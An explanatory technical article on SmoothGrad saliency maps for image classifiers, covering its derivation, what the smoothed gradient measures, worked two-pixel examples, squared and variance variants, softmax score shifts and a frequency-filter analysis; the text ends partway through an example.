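# What SmoothGrad saliency maps can and cannot explain about image classifiers

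## What is a saliency map, and how does SmoothGrad make one?

SmoothGrad is a method for showing which pixels matter to an image classifier's output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google introduced it in *SmoothGrad* (2017). The method produces a saliency map, a grid with one number per pixel, which researchers usually display as a heatmap with larger numbers shown brighter. Many papers, including the original, call it a "sensitivity map".

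An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training on labelled photographs sets the values of the weights. The input is a list of the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, so a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers. The output is a list of class scores, or logits, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A final operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

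Saliency maps usually explain a classifier's raw class scores rather than its probabilities. The probability of "gazelle" can rise because the gazelle score has risen, or only because the scores of other classes have fallen. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman preferred raw scores when they used gradients to synthesise a typical image of a class. Their 2013 paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought gradient saliency maps to deep image classifiers and computed them from the same scores.

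### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues began with a classifier simple enough to read directly. Suppose the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values $x$ plus a constant:

$$S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

Here the size of each weight is a fair measure of how much its pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one particular image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values:

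$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

This is the plain gradient, which papers also call the vanilla gradient. Each entry is the rate at which the class score rises or falls as one pixel value changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives an example in which only the red value of one pixel is raised, from 232 to 233, and the classifier is run again. If the cat score goes from 96.5% to 96.4%, the derivative for that red value is roughly minus 0.1 percentage points per step. The example uses a probability, but the arithmetic is the same for a logit. Repeating this for every red, green and blue value in a single image of the size above would take more than 150,000 runs. Backpropagation, which also computes the weight adjustments during training, gives all the derivatives with one forward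 and one backward pass through the network.

Each pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues reduced these to one by keeping the largest absolute value. This choice affects how the map looks, as does capping the few most extreme values.

The resulting map carries information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used it in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program must draw a box around each object it names. Their network was trained only on image labels, without boxes. It had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose training included object locations. The result depended partly on a colour-segmentation step, which expanded the brightest patches of the map into whole objects, because the map alone might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

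### Why the map is speckled, and earlier repairs

A plain-gradient map looks noisy. In the one Smilkov and colleagues show for a photograph of a gazelle, bright dots are scattered over the animal and its surroundings, and at best they roughly match the regions a person would pick out.

One known weakness of the gradient is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives the input no importance, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (usually all black) to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. In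 the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives the input an importance of 1, which equals the full change in output. With many pixels, the entries of an Integrated Gradients map likewise add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

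Another fix changes backpropagation itself. Most of these networks contain many ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the returning signal wherever a ReLU's input was negative. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg et al. (2014) proposed in *Striving for Simplicity*, also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. The resulting maps are much sharper, but they are no longer gradients of the class score, as Springenberg et al. acknowledge.

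*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) highlights regions of an image rather than single pixels. It follows the gradient back only as far as a late convolutional layer, where the network's intermediate results form a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. For VGG, a widely used network, the resulting map is 14 by 14 cells, which is too coarse to show fine detail.

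### The conjecture behind SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle may instead come from sharp, small-scale fluctuations in the derivative of the class score. Training does not specifically encourage this derivative to vary smoothly, and a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at every border. If an image lies among many such borders, the gradient at that exact point is a poor guide to the gradient very close by.

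To show the effect, Smilkov and colleagues took one image and one pixel and moved the image a very short way in a random direction, drawn from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A person cannot tell the first and last images apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely. They plotted these derivatives as a share of the largest entry in the whole gradient, which shows that the swings were not just large relative to a negligible quantity.

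An example from one pixel in one image shows that such fluctuations occur in a real classifier, but not how much of the visible speckle they account for. If they account for most of it, an obvious remedy is to replace the gradient at the image itself with an average of the gradients at nearby inputs.

### The algorithm and its settings

An exact average over all images near a given one is out of reach, since the space of images has as many dimensions as the image has numbers. SmoothGrad estimates it by random sampling:

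$$\text{SmoothGrad}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + z_1) + M_c(x + z_2) + \dots + M_c(x + z_n)}{n}$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_n$ are separate draws of Gaussian noise, each the size of the image.

The user picks an image $x$, a class $c$ (normally the one the classifier chose), a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$. The program copies the image and adds a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. It runs the noisy copy through the network and backpropagates from the score of class $c$ to get a plain-gradient map of that copy. It does this $n$ times with fresh noise, then averages the maps entry by entry. Random differences between the maps tend to cancel in the average, leaving what the maps share. The method doesn't require retraining the network or changing its structure, but it takes $n$ times as much computation as a plain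 gradient. When the program averages signed values, the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as a percentage of the pixel range, the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. They compared several levels on five gazelle photographs, with 50 copies each, and judged that 10 to 20% gave the best balance between a sharp map and one that keeps the structure of the original image, though the best level varied from image to image. For pixel values from 0 to 255, this means a standard deviation of about 25 to 51, which makes the image obviously grainy. SmoothGrad therefore averages over a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which they had demonstrated the fluctuations, where the changes to the image were invisible.

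*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* reports little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. This is expected because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Averaging 50 copies cuts the error to about a seventh of what it is with one copy, and averaging 100 cuts it only to a tenth.

Both recommendations are based on judging the maps by eye, but they have lasted. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) used 10% noise and 50 copies to clean up its heatmaps, and *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* (Tera, Chinthaginjala and colleagues, 2026) still counts SmoothGrad among the methods that make saliency maps clearer.

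### The evidence of 2017

The original experiments used Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet challenge photographs, and a small convolutional network taken from a programming tutorial and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, looking for two qualities.

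SmoothGrad's inventors called a map visually coherent if its highlights fell on the object of interest and not on the background. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some images but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. The inventors made these judgements themselves, and the paper gives no tally of them, but they put the maps for more than 200 images online for readers to inspect.

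Discriminativity is how well the maps separate two objects in the same image. If a photograph contains a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. For a few such images, Smilkov and colleagues computed one map per class, rescaled both to between 0 and 1, subtracted one from the other, and coloured the difference from blue to red. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best and Guided Backpropagation worst. Smilkov and colleagues did not explain this ranking and listed it as an open question.

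Two other results fit the idea that SmoothGrad's maps are more coherent because it averages over noise. Applying the same averaging to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation made their maps more coherent too. Training a network on noisy images also cleaned up its plain-gradient maps, and combining this training with SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than either did alone.

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth to score saliency maps against, meaning no independent record of which pixels the network relied on. They also acknowledged that the speckle might describe the network accurately, since pixels that look randomly scattered to a person might be central to its decision. They called their account of the fluctuating derivative a conjecture supported by a plausibility argument, and added that the sharpening might have other causes, for instance that random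 noise affects some textures more than others.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model uses to reach its output, and its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction doesn't depend on language. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case, because people will act on it. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the program reached it.

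Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also recommend asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something and critics can always find a counterexample.

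By this standard, the 2017 comparison measured plausibility. Its criterion of visual coherence counts highlights on the background as a fault, which assumes that the classifier didn't use the background. A faithful map should show whether it did. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their own method also marks pixels on the leaf. An object's setting may well contribute to the prediction, and if the leaf did here, a map that marked only the butterfly would look better but be less accurate.

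## What does a SmoothGrad map measure?

Whether a saliency map is accurate depends on what it is a map of, and for SmoothGrad the answer is exact. Its entries are the slopes of a second function, the smoothed classifier, whose score for a class is the original classifier's average score over noisy copies of the image:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[S_c(x + z)]$$

Here $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible draws of it. To see where the slopes come from, brighten one pixel of the image slightly. The same pixel brightens by the same amount in every noisy copy, each copy's score changes at that copy's own rate, and the average score changes at the average of those rates:

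$$\nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\nabla S_c(x + z)]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. Getting from one side to the other requires swapping averaging and differentiating, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says is valid if the gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. A ReLU network meets this condition because it has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient takes finitely many values and is bounded.

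Any finite number of copies gives an estimate of this average. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) that the number of copies that is enough for a given accuracy grows with the square of the largest gradient, but only with the logarithm of the number of pixels.

The identity holds only if the program averages signed derivatives. Suppose the derivative for some pixel is +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half. The signed average is 0, which is correct for the smoothed classifier because brightening the pixel raises the score in as many copies as it lowers it. The average of the absolute values is 3, which is not the smoothed classifier's slope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* raises this objection to the formula it gives for SmoothGrad, which takes absolute values before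 averaging. The original formula of Smilkov and colleagues averages signed maps. Taking absolute values afterwards to draw the heatmap only discards the sign of a correct slope. Papers and programs differ on the order of these two steps, so it is worth checking which order produced a given map.

### How far away the samples are

Because a ReLU network has one fixed gradient per linear region, the average takes a concrete form:

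$$\nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \sum_k P_k \, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the gradient of the score for class $c$ in region $k$ and $P_k$ is the probability that a noisy copy lands in that region. The plain gradient is the $w_k$ of a single region, the one that contains the image. The original score has corners at the borders between regions, while the smoothed score has derivatives of every order.

It is natural to picture these regions as the image's immediate surroundings, and that picture is wrong. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a noise level of 0.1. Each of the 150,528 values moves by about 0.1, and the squares of these moves add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem, to a total distance of

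$$0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$$

An all-black image and an all-white one are 388 apart, so every noisy copy lies about 39, a tenth of that distance, from the original image. This distance has a standard deviation of only about 0.07 across draws, so the copies form a thin shell around the image, with practically none inside it. The image's own linear region contributes to the average only to the extent that it reaches the shell.

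In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) use the same product of noise level and square root of dimension to bound the distance between a SmoothGrad map and the plain gradient of the same network. The distance is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of pixel values and the constant depends on the size of the network's weights. This upper bound allows the two maps to differ a great deal but doesn't prove that they do. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe SmoothGrad as explaining a smooth surrogate of the network, and call the discrepancy from the original an "explanation gap".

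There is a second way to describe the same quantity, and it may be the easier one to keep in mind. Feed the classifier many noisy copies, record its score for each, and fit a linear function to the results by least squares. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the weights of this fit equal the SmoothGrad map once the number of copies is large. For a single pixel value $a_i$ the weight is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(a_i,\, S_c(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

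where $a$ is a noisy copy and the covariance measures how far the pixel and the score rise and fall together. (No gradient appears in the formula, so outputs alone are enough to estimate it.) A SmoothGrad map is thus the best linear summary of the score over the whole cloud of noisy copies. Nothing in the map indicates whether that summary is a good one.

One early analysis disputes that any smoothing takes place. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expand SmoothGrad as a Taylor series around the image. The first term is the plain gradient $M_c$. The next is

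$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_m \frac{\partial^2 M_c}{\partial x_m^2}$$

and later terms contain still higher derivatives. Since they find no separate term for a smoothing effect, they conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. The series is right but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because this is exactly the series one obtains by averaging any sufficiently smooth function with a Gaussian. The smoothing is in the sum of the terms. The expansion is also awkward for real networks. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network every derivative of the gradient is zero, so the series would reduce to the plain gradient, whereas the actual difference comes entirely from crossing borders. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, and answer that a network can approximate any smooth function. But two functions with nearly equal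 values can have very different derivatives, and the series consists of derivatives.

### A worked example with two pixels

An invented classifier with only two pixels shows how far the smoothed classifier can depart from the original. It chooses between classes A and B. Its margin, the score for A minus the score for B, is

$$m(x) = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.02\,\sin(200\,x_2)$$

so a positive margin means A and a negative one means B. The first pixel has a gentle, steady effect. The second adds a ripple, never larger than 0.02 in either direction, that goes through a full cycle each time $x_2$ changes by 0.031.

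The image is $x = (0.2,\ 0.02)$. The steady part is $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.0100$ and the ripple is $0.02 \times \sin(4) = -0.0151$. The margin is their sum, about −0.005, so the classifier's answer is B.

The plain gradient is

$$\left(0.05,\ \ 4\cos(200\,x_2)\right) = (0.05,\ -2.61)$$

The ripple is low but steep, so it dominates the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give a more general version of this example in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They add a sine wave of tiny height and very high frequency to a network's training loss, which barely changes the loss but can change its gradient by any amount.

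With a noise level of 0.1, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several full cycles of the ripple in $x_2$. The upward and downward slopes nearly cancel, which shrinks the ripple's contribution to the second entry by a factor of $e^{-200}$. The factor is this small because Gaussian averaging suppresses fast oscillations far more strongly than slow ones. The SmoothGrad map is therefore (0.05, about 0). The smoothed classifier's margin is just the steady part, +0.01, so it predicts A. The map describes the slopes of the smoothed classifier perfectly, but the original classifier assigns this image to a different class.

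Lowering $x_2$ by 0.0017 is enough to change the original classifier's predicted class. This takes $200\,x_2$ from 4 to about 3.665, where the sine equals −0.5 and the two parts of the margin cancel. Changing the class with $x_1$ instead requires raising it by 0.10, about 60 times as much. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, these changes are less than half a step for $x_2$ and 26 steps for $x_1$. SmoothGrad nevertheless ranks $x_1$ first and assigns $x_2$ no importance.

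Over the noisy copies, the trend in $x_1$ accounts for one ninth of the margin's variance, and the ripple accounts for the other eight ninths. SmoothGrad misses the ripple entirely because a linear fit cannot represent it.

These values assume an unlimited number of copies. The derivative for $x_2$ varies between −4 and 4, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so an average over 50 copies still has a random error of about 0.4, eight times the entry for $x_1$. Sampling error alone would make a 50-copy map rank $x_2$ first about nine times out of ten. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 3,200 copies. The advice that 50 copies are enough is based on how maps of ordinary photographs look, and it doesn't apply to every function.

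This classifier was not trained, and its ripple is extreme, so the example proves only that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad can both be computed correctly and still rank the pixels in opposite orders. The rankings can differ because the plain gradient identifies which tiny change would alter the score most, while SmoothGrad measures which way the score tends to move when every pixel varies widely at once.

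### Squares and variances

Two variants of SmoothGrad use the same noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives over the copies. Writing $g_i$ for the derivative of the score with respect to pixel $i$ at a random noisy copy, the three maps are

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i = \mathbb{E}[g_i], \qquad \text{SmoothGrad-Squared}_i = \mathbb{E}[g_i^2], \qquad \text{VarGrad}_i = \mathbb{E}[g_i^2] - \mathbb{E}[g_i]^2$$

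Rearranging the last formula shows how they are related:

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}_i = (\text{SmoothGrad}_i)^2 + \text{VarGrad}_i$$

The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore adds back, as a positive amount, the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away. In the two-pixel example this reverses the ranking:

| Map of the margin at (0.2, 0.02), noise level 0.1 | Entry for $x_1$ | Entry for $x_2$ |
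|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.05 | −2.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.05 | about 0 |
| Average of absolute derivatives | 0.05 | about 2.55 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.0025 | about 8 |
| VarGrad | 0 | about 8 |

The difference matters in practice because a map labeled "SmoothGrad" may have been made with either formula. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the open-source SmoothGrad code uses the squared version by default, though the 2017 paper never described it. A researcher who ran that code with its default setting got a map of typical steepness and may have read it as a map of average slope.

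VarGrad is even further from a gradient. Adding a fixed amount to the derivative at every copy leaves the variance unchanged, so VarGrad does not depend on the level of the gradient, as Seo and colleagues prove for smooth functions. For a small noise level, its leading term is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared second derivatives, a measure of curvature. A plain weighted sum of pixels is the only kind of classifier that its gradient explains completely, yet VarGrad is zero everywhere on it, however large the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore cannot be right to group VarGrad with SmoothGrad as an estimate of a smoothed model's gradient.

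### Sensitivity and contribution

All of these maps describe how the score responds to changes in the image. A person who asks why a classifier answered "gazelle" often wants to know instead how much each part of the image contributed to the score. The difference is easy to see when the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The sensitivity to pixel $i$ is then its weight $w_i$, while its contribution, as Smilkov and colleagues remark, is $w_i x_i$, the weight times the pixel's value. The weights are the same for every image, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad would both return the same map for a gazelle, a fireboat and a blank page. The contributions vary with the image and, together with the constant, add up to the score.

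The margin of the two-pixel classifier can also be divided into contributions, because each pixel affects it separately and an all-black image has a margin of 0. The contributions are +0.010 from $x_1$ and −0.015 from $x_2$, which add up to −0.005, so the answer is B because of the second pixel. SmoothGrad omits that pixel altogether. The plain gradient ranks it first, but the gradient's sign shows only how a small increase in the pixel would change the margin, not whether the pixel contributed towards A or B.

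Saturation separates sensitivity from contribution even more sharply. The one-input network that Sundararajan and colleagues used to illustrate it is

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

whose slope is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it, so the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. One might hope that SmoothGrad repairs this, since some noisy copies could fall back onto the slope. Its value here is the probability that a copy lands below 1. With a noise level of 0.2 this requires a draw five standard deviations below the mean:

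$$P(2 + z < 1) = P(z < -1) \approx 0.0000003$$

or about 3 in ten million. With 50 copies the computed value would almost certainly be exactly 0. Raising the noise level to 1 would lift the value to 0.16, but noise of that size drowns an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The difficulty can be greater in an image because SmoothGrad adds independent noise to each pixel. Suppose the input to the plateau is the average of 100 pixel values instead of a single value. The noise largely cancels, so noise of 0.2 in each pixel moves the average by only about 0.02, and the slope is now fifty standard deviations away. A feature that spans many pixels, such as the overall brightness of a patch, can be decisive but saturated, and pixel noise will hardly ever change it enough to reveal that it is decisive.

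The field's terminology only partly reflects this distinction. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) classes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as "output-sensitivity methods" and says that they do not represent attributions in the classical sense, though it acknowledges that people often group them with attribution methods. Multiplying a gradient map by the image is a common way to turn sensitivities into something like contributions, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as 0, the resulting map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

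### Adding the same amount to every score

So far the class score itself has been taken as given. Srinivas and Fleuret question that starting point. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum over all classes. If some quantity $g(x)$ is added to every score, each exponential grows by the same factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

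Adding the same amount $g$ to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. The amount $g$ can be any function of the image, as long as it is the same for all classes. The classifiers with and without $g$ then give the same probabilities, and therefore the same answers, for every image, but adding $g$ also adds its gradient to each class's map. For example, if $g$ is five times the brightness of the top left pixel, every class's map increases by 5 at that pixel, even though this change affects no decision. Averaging over noise doesn't remove the extra 5, because it is the same for every noisy copy of the image.

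Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to VGG19, a large network trained on ImageNet, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added up the activations in the upper left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the original network's Grad-CAM map highlighted the ball, while the altered network's map highlighted the upper left corner. The altered network's maps also highlighted that corner for the class "maze" in the same photograph and for a picture of a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the alteration, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so has a derivative of zero with respect to the added amount. The demonstration uses Grad-CAM rather than SmoothGrad, but the algebra applies to any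 method that differentiates a single raw score.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual scores and their gradients "are meaningless on their own", and advise practitioners to avoid maps based on them. The algebra doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It shows that a network could have a misleading common term, and Lerma and Lucas deliberately built such a network, but neither result shows that ordinary training produces one. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes that training doesn't push a classifier to relate common shifts to image features systematically, so the term could be almost anything and could be harmless.

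Srinivas and Fleuret found that the class score of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, was higher on average for noisy copies of images than for the clean originals. Noise does not normally make a picture easier to recognise, so part of that rise was presumably common to many classes. They also asked why gradient maps look as orderly as they do if nothing forces them to. They hypothesise that the scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient of a class's score points towards more typical images of that class.

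To test the hypothesis, they trained versions of the network with this hidden image model strengthened or weakened. They then replaced the pixels that each version's gradient ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the strengthened network identified unimportant pixels better than maps from the ordinary one, even when they tested the ordinary network, and maps from the weakened network did worst. These results fit the hypothesis, but the versions also differed in accuracy, from 72.2% for the strengthened network to 78.0% for the ordinary one. The interventions therefore changed the network's decisions as well as the common term, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

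Differentiating the difference between two class scores answers the objection, because the common term $g$ appears in both scores and cancels. This is why the two-pixel example used a margin. Since SmoothGrad is linear, the SmoothGrad map of a score difference is the difference of two ordinary SmoothGrad maps made with the same noise level. The 2017 paper compared two objects in nearly this way, but Smilkov and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting. Because the two maps were rescaled differently, the common term no longer cancels.

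A score difference requires a choice of rival class, and the map for "gazelle rather than fireboat" may look nothing like the map for "gazelle rather than impala". The logarithm of the probability includes all the rivals at once:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_j p_j \left(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j\right)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is a sum of score-difference maps, each weighted by the rival class's probability. The gradient of the probability is this sum multiplied by $p_c$, as follows from the derivation in a companion paper by Lerma and Lucas (2023), *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* If the classifier is 99.9% sure of its answer, the rivals' weights total only 0.001 and the gradient nearly vanishes. This matters little for a single plain-gradient map, since the display rescales the values. But SmoothGrad averages over many noisy copies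 of the image, and those on which the classifier is confident contribute almost nothing. The map therefore mostly reflects the copies on which noise has made the classifier less confident. Using the score difference from one fixed rival avoids this problem.

Changing the target output also changes what the map explains, sometimes usefully. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog in which Grad-CAM on the raw "tiger cat" score also highlighted the boxer. Using the probability instead amounts to subtracting the maps of the other classes, which removes regions that support another class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise found that backpropagating from the softmax output gives explanations of why an image belongs to one class and not another.

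Maps of the probability are not necessarily better than maps of the raw score, even though a term common to all class scores doesn't affect them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests maps by planting a known trigger in the images and checking whether the maps find it. The results of gradient methods varied considerably between the two targets, and maps of the raw score located the trigger better.

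## Does SmoothGrad remove noise or information?

Backpropagation computes derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, so the speckle in a plain-gradient map is not a measurement error, and a second run on the same image gives the same speckle. Smilkov and colleagues called it noise because they suspected that it comes from local fluctuations in the derivative that have no bearing on the classification. They left open the possibility that the network relies on fine detail and the scattered dots show where, in which case SmoothGrad removes part of the explanation rather than irrelevant speckle.

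The derivative fluctuates under both readings, but they differ on how much the fluctuations affect the score. More evidence that it fluctuates therefore cannot show which reading is right. Judging the effect on the score requires a way to separate fine detail from broad trends.

### How the gradient and the noise act as filters

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2024), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-Based Explanation Methods*, borrow such a separation from signal processing. If one pixel changes gradually from black (0) to white (1) while every other pixel stays fixed, the class score traces a curve. Fourier analysis expresses this curve as a sum of waves. Each wave has a height, the most it can raise or lower the score, and a frequency $\omega$, the number of full cycles it completes between black and white.

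"High frequency" here means that the score rises and falls many times as a single pixel brightens. In image processing, the term usually refers to detail such as fur or fine print, where light and dark alternate over a short distance. Either kind of high frequency can occur without the other, so a pixel in a clear sky can have a high-frequency effect on the score. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour observe that the two kinds tend to occur together in practice, but their filter analysis doesn't depend on this.

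Differentiating a wave of height $a$ multiplies its height by $2\pi\omega$:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\, a\sin(2\pi\omega x) = 2\pi\omega\, a\cos(2\pi\omega x)$$

A wave of height 1 that completes half a cycle between black and white has a steepest slope of 3.14, and so does a ripple of height 0.01 that completes 50 cycles. The two contribute equally to the gradient, although the ripple changes the score by only a hundredth as much.

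Averaging over noisy copies works in the opposite direction. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the height of each wave by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. At a noise level of 0.1 the slow wave keeps 95% of its height, and practically nothing remains of the ripple. SmoothGrad both differentiates and averages, so it multiplies each wave by

$$2\pi\omega\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

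This factor is zero at frequency zero, rises to a peak at $\omega = 1/(2\pi\sigma)$ and then falls. It is a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle band of frequencies and suppresses the rest. More noise lowers the peak frequency, from 1.6 cycles between black and white at 10% noise to 0.8, less than one full cycle, at 20%. At the noise levels that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, SmoothGrad therefore responds mostly to broad changes in the score.

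When a wave involves several pixels, $\omega^2$ in the exponent becomes the sum of their squared frequencies. This favours features that cover an area. If the score oscillates with the average brightness of 100 pixels, the noise mostly cancels in the average, so it damps the wave as if its frequency were ten times lower. The noise damps an oscillation tied to a single pixel at its full frequency, which may partly explain why smoothed maps look less speckled.

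Signed SmoothGrad misses some information at every noise level. Because the noise is symmetric around the image, the map reflects only how the effect of brightening a pixel differs from the effect of darkening it. If a pixel already has the best value for the class, and the score drops equally in both directions, its entry in the map is zero, however large the drop. The plain gradient is also zero there, so this loss comes from using gradients at all.

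### The formula for SmoothGrad-Squared

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour concentrate on SmoothGrad-Squared, for which they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f(x+z))^2\right] \propto \int \|\omega\|^2\, S_f(\omega)\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}\, d\omega$$

Here $f$ is the logarithm of the class probability, and $S_f(\omega)$ is the power of $f$ at frequency $\omega$, which grows with the square of the wave's height. The rest of the expression, $\|\omega\|^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}$, is again a band-pass filter. The factor $\|\omega\|^2$ comes from the gradient and grows with frequency, while the exponential comes from the noise and shrinks as frequency increases.

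The formula for damping high frequencies is exact for signed SmoothGrad, but the version for squares doesn't hold in general. The two-pixel classifier is a counterexample, because its SmoothGrad-Squared entry for the fast ripple is about 8, whereas the formula would multiply the ripple's contribution by $e^{-800}$. The derivation wrongly replaces an average of squares with the square of a weighted average, which drops the variance. SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore a much weaker low-pass filter than the formula implies, and can keep a lot of the fine detail that signed SmoothGrad discards.

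### Important at one noise level, unimportant at another

If each noise level selects its own frequency band, two noise levels can rank the same pixels in opposite orders. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour argue this with two pixels that contribute equally overall but at different frequencies. With little noise, the higher-frequency pixel ranks first because the gradient amplifies it. With more noise, averaging suppresses it and the other pixel ranks first. Mehrpanah et al. state the result for SmoothGrad-Squared, and their proof relies on the faulty formula, but the same argument is sound for signed SmoothGrad.

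An invented score makes the reversal concrete:

$$S(x) = \sin\big(2\pi(x_1 - 0.5)\big) + \sin\big(8\pi(x_2 - 0.5)\big)$$

Both waves have height 1, so either pixel can change the score by the same amount. The first wave completes one cycle as its pixel goes from black to white, and the second completes four. For a mid-grey image, where both pixels equal 0.5, the exact entries are as follows, after dividing SmoothGrad's by $2\pi$ and SmoothGrad-Squared's by $(2\pi)^2$.

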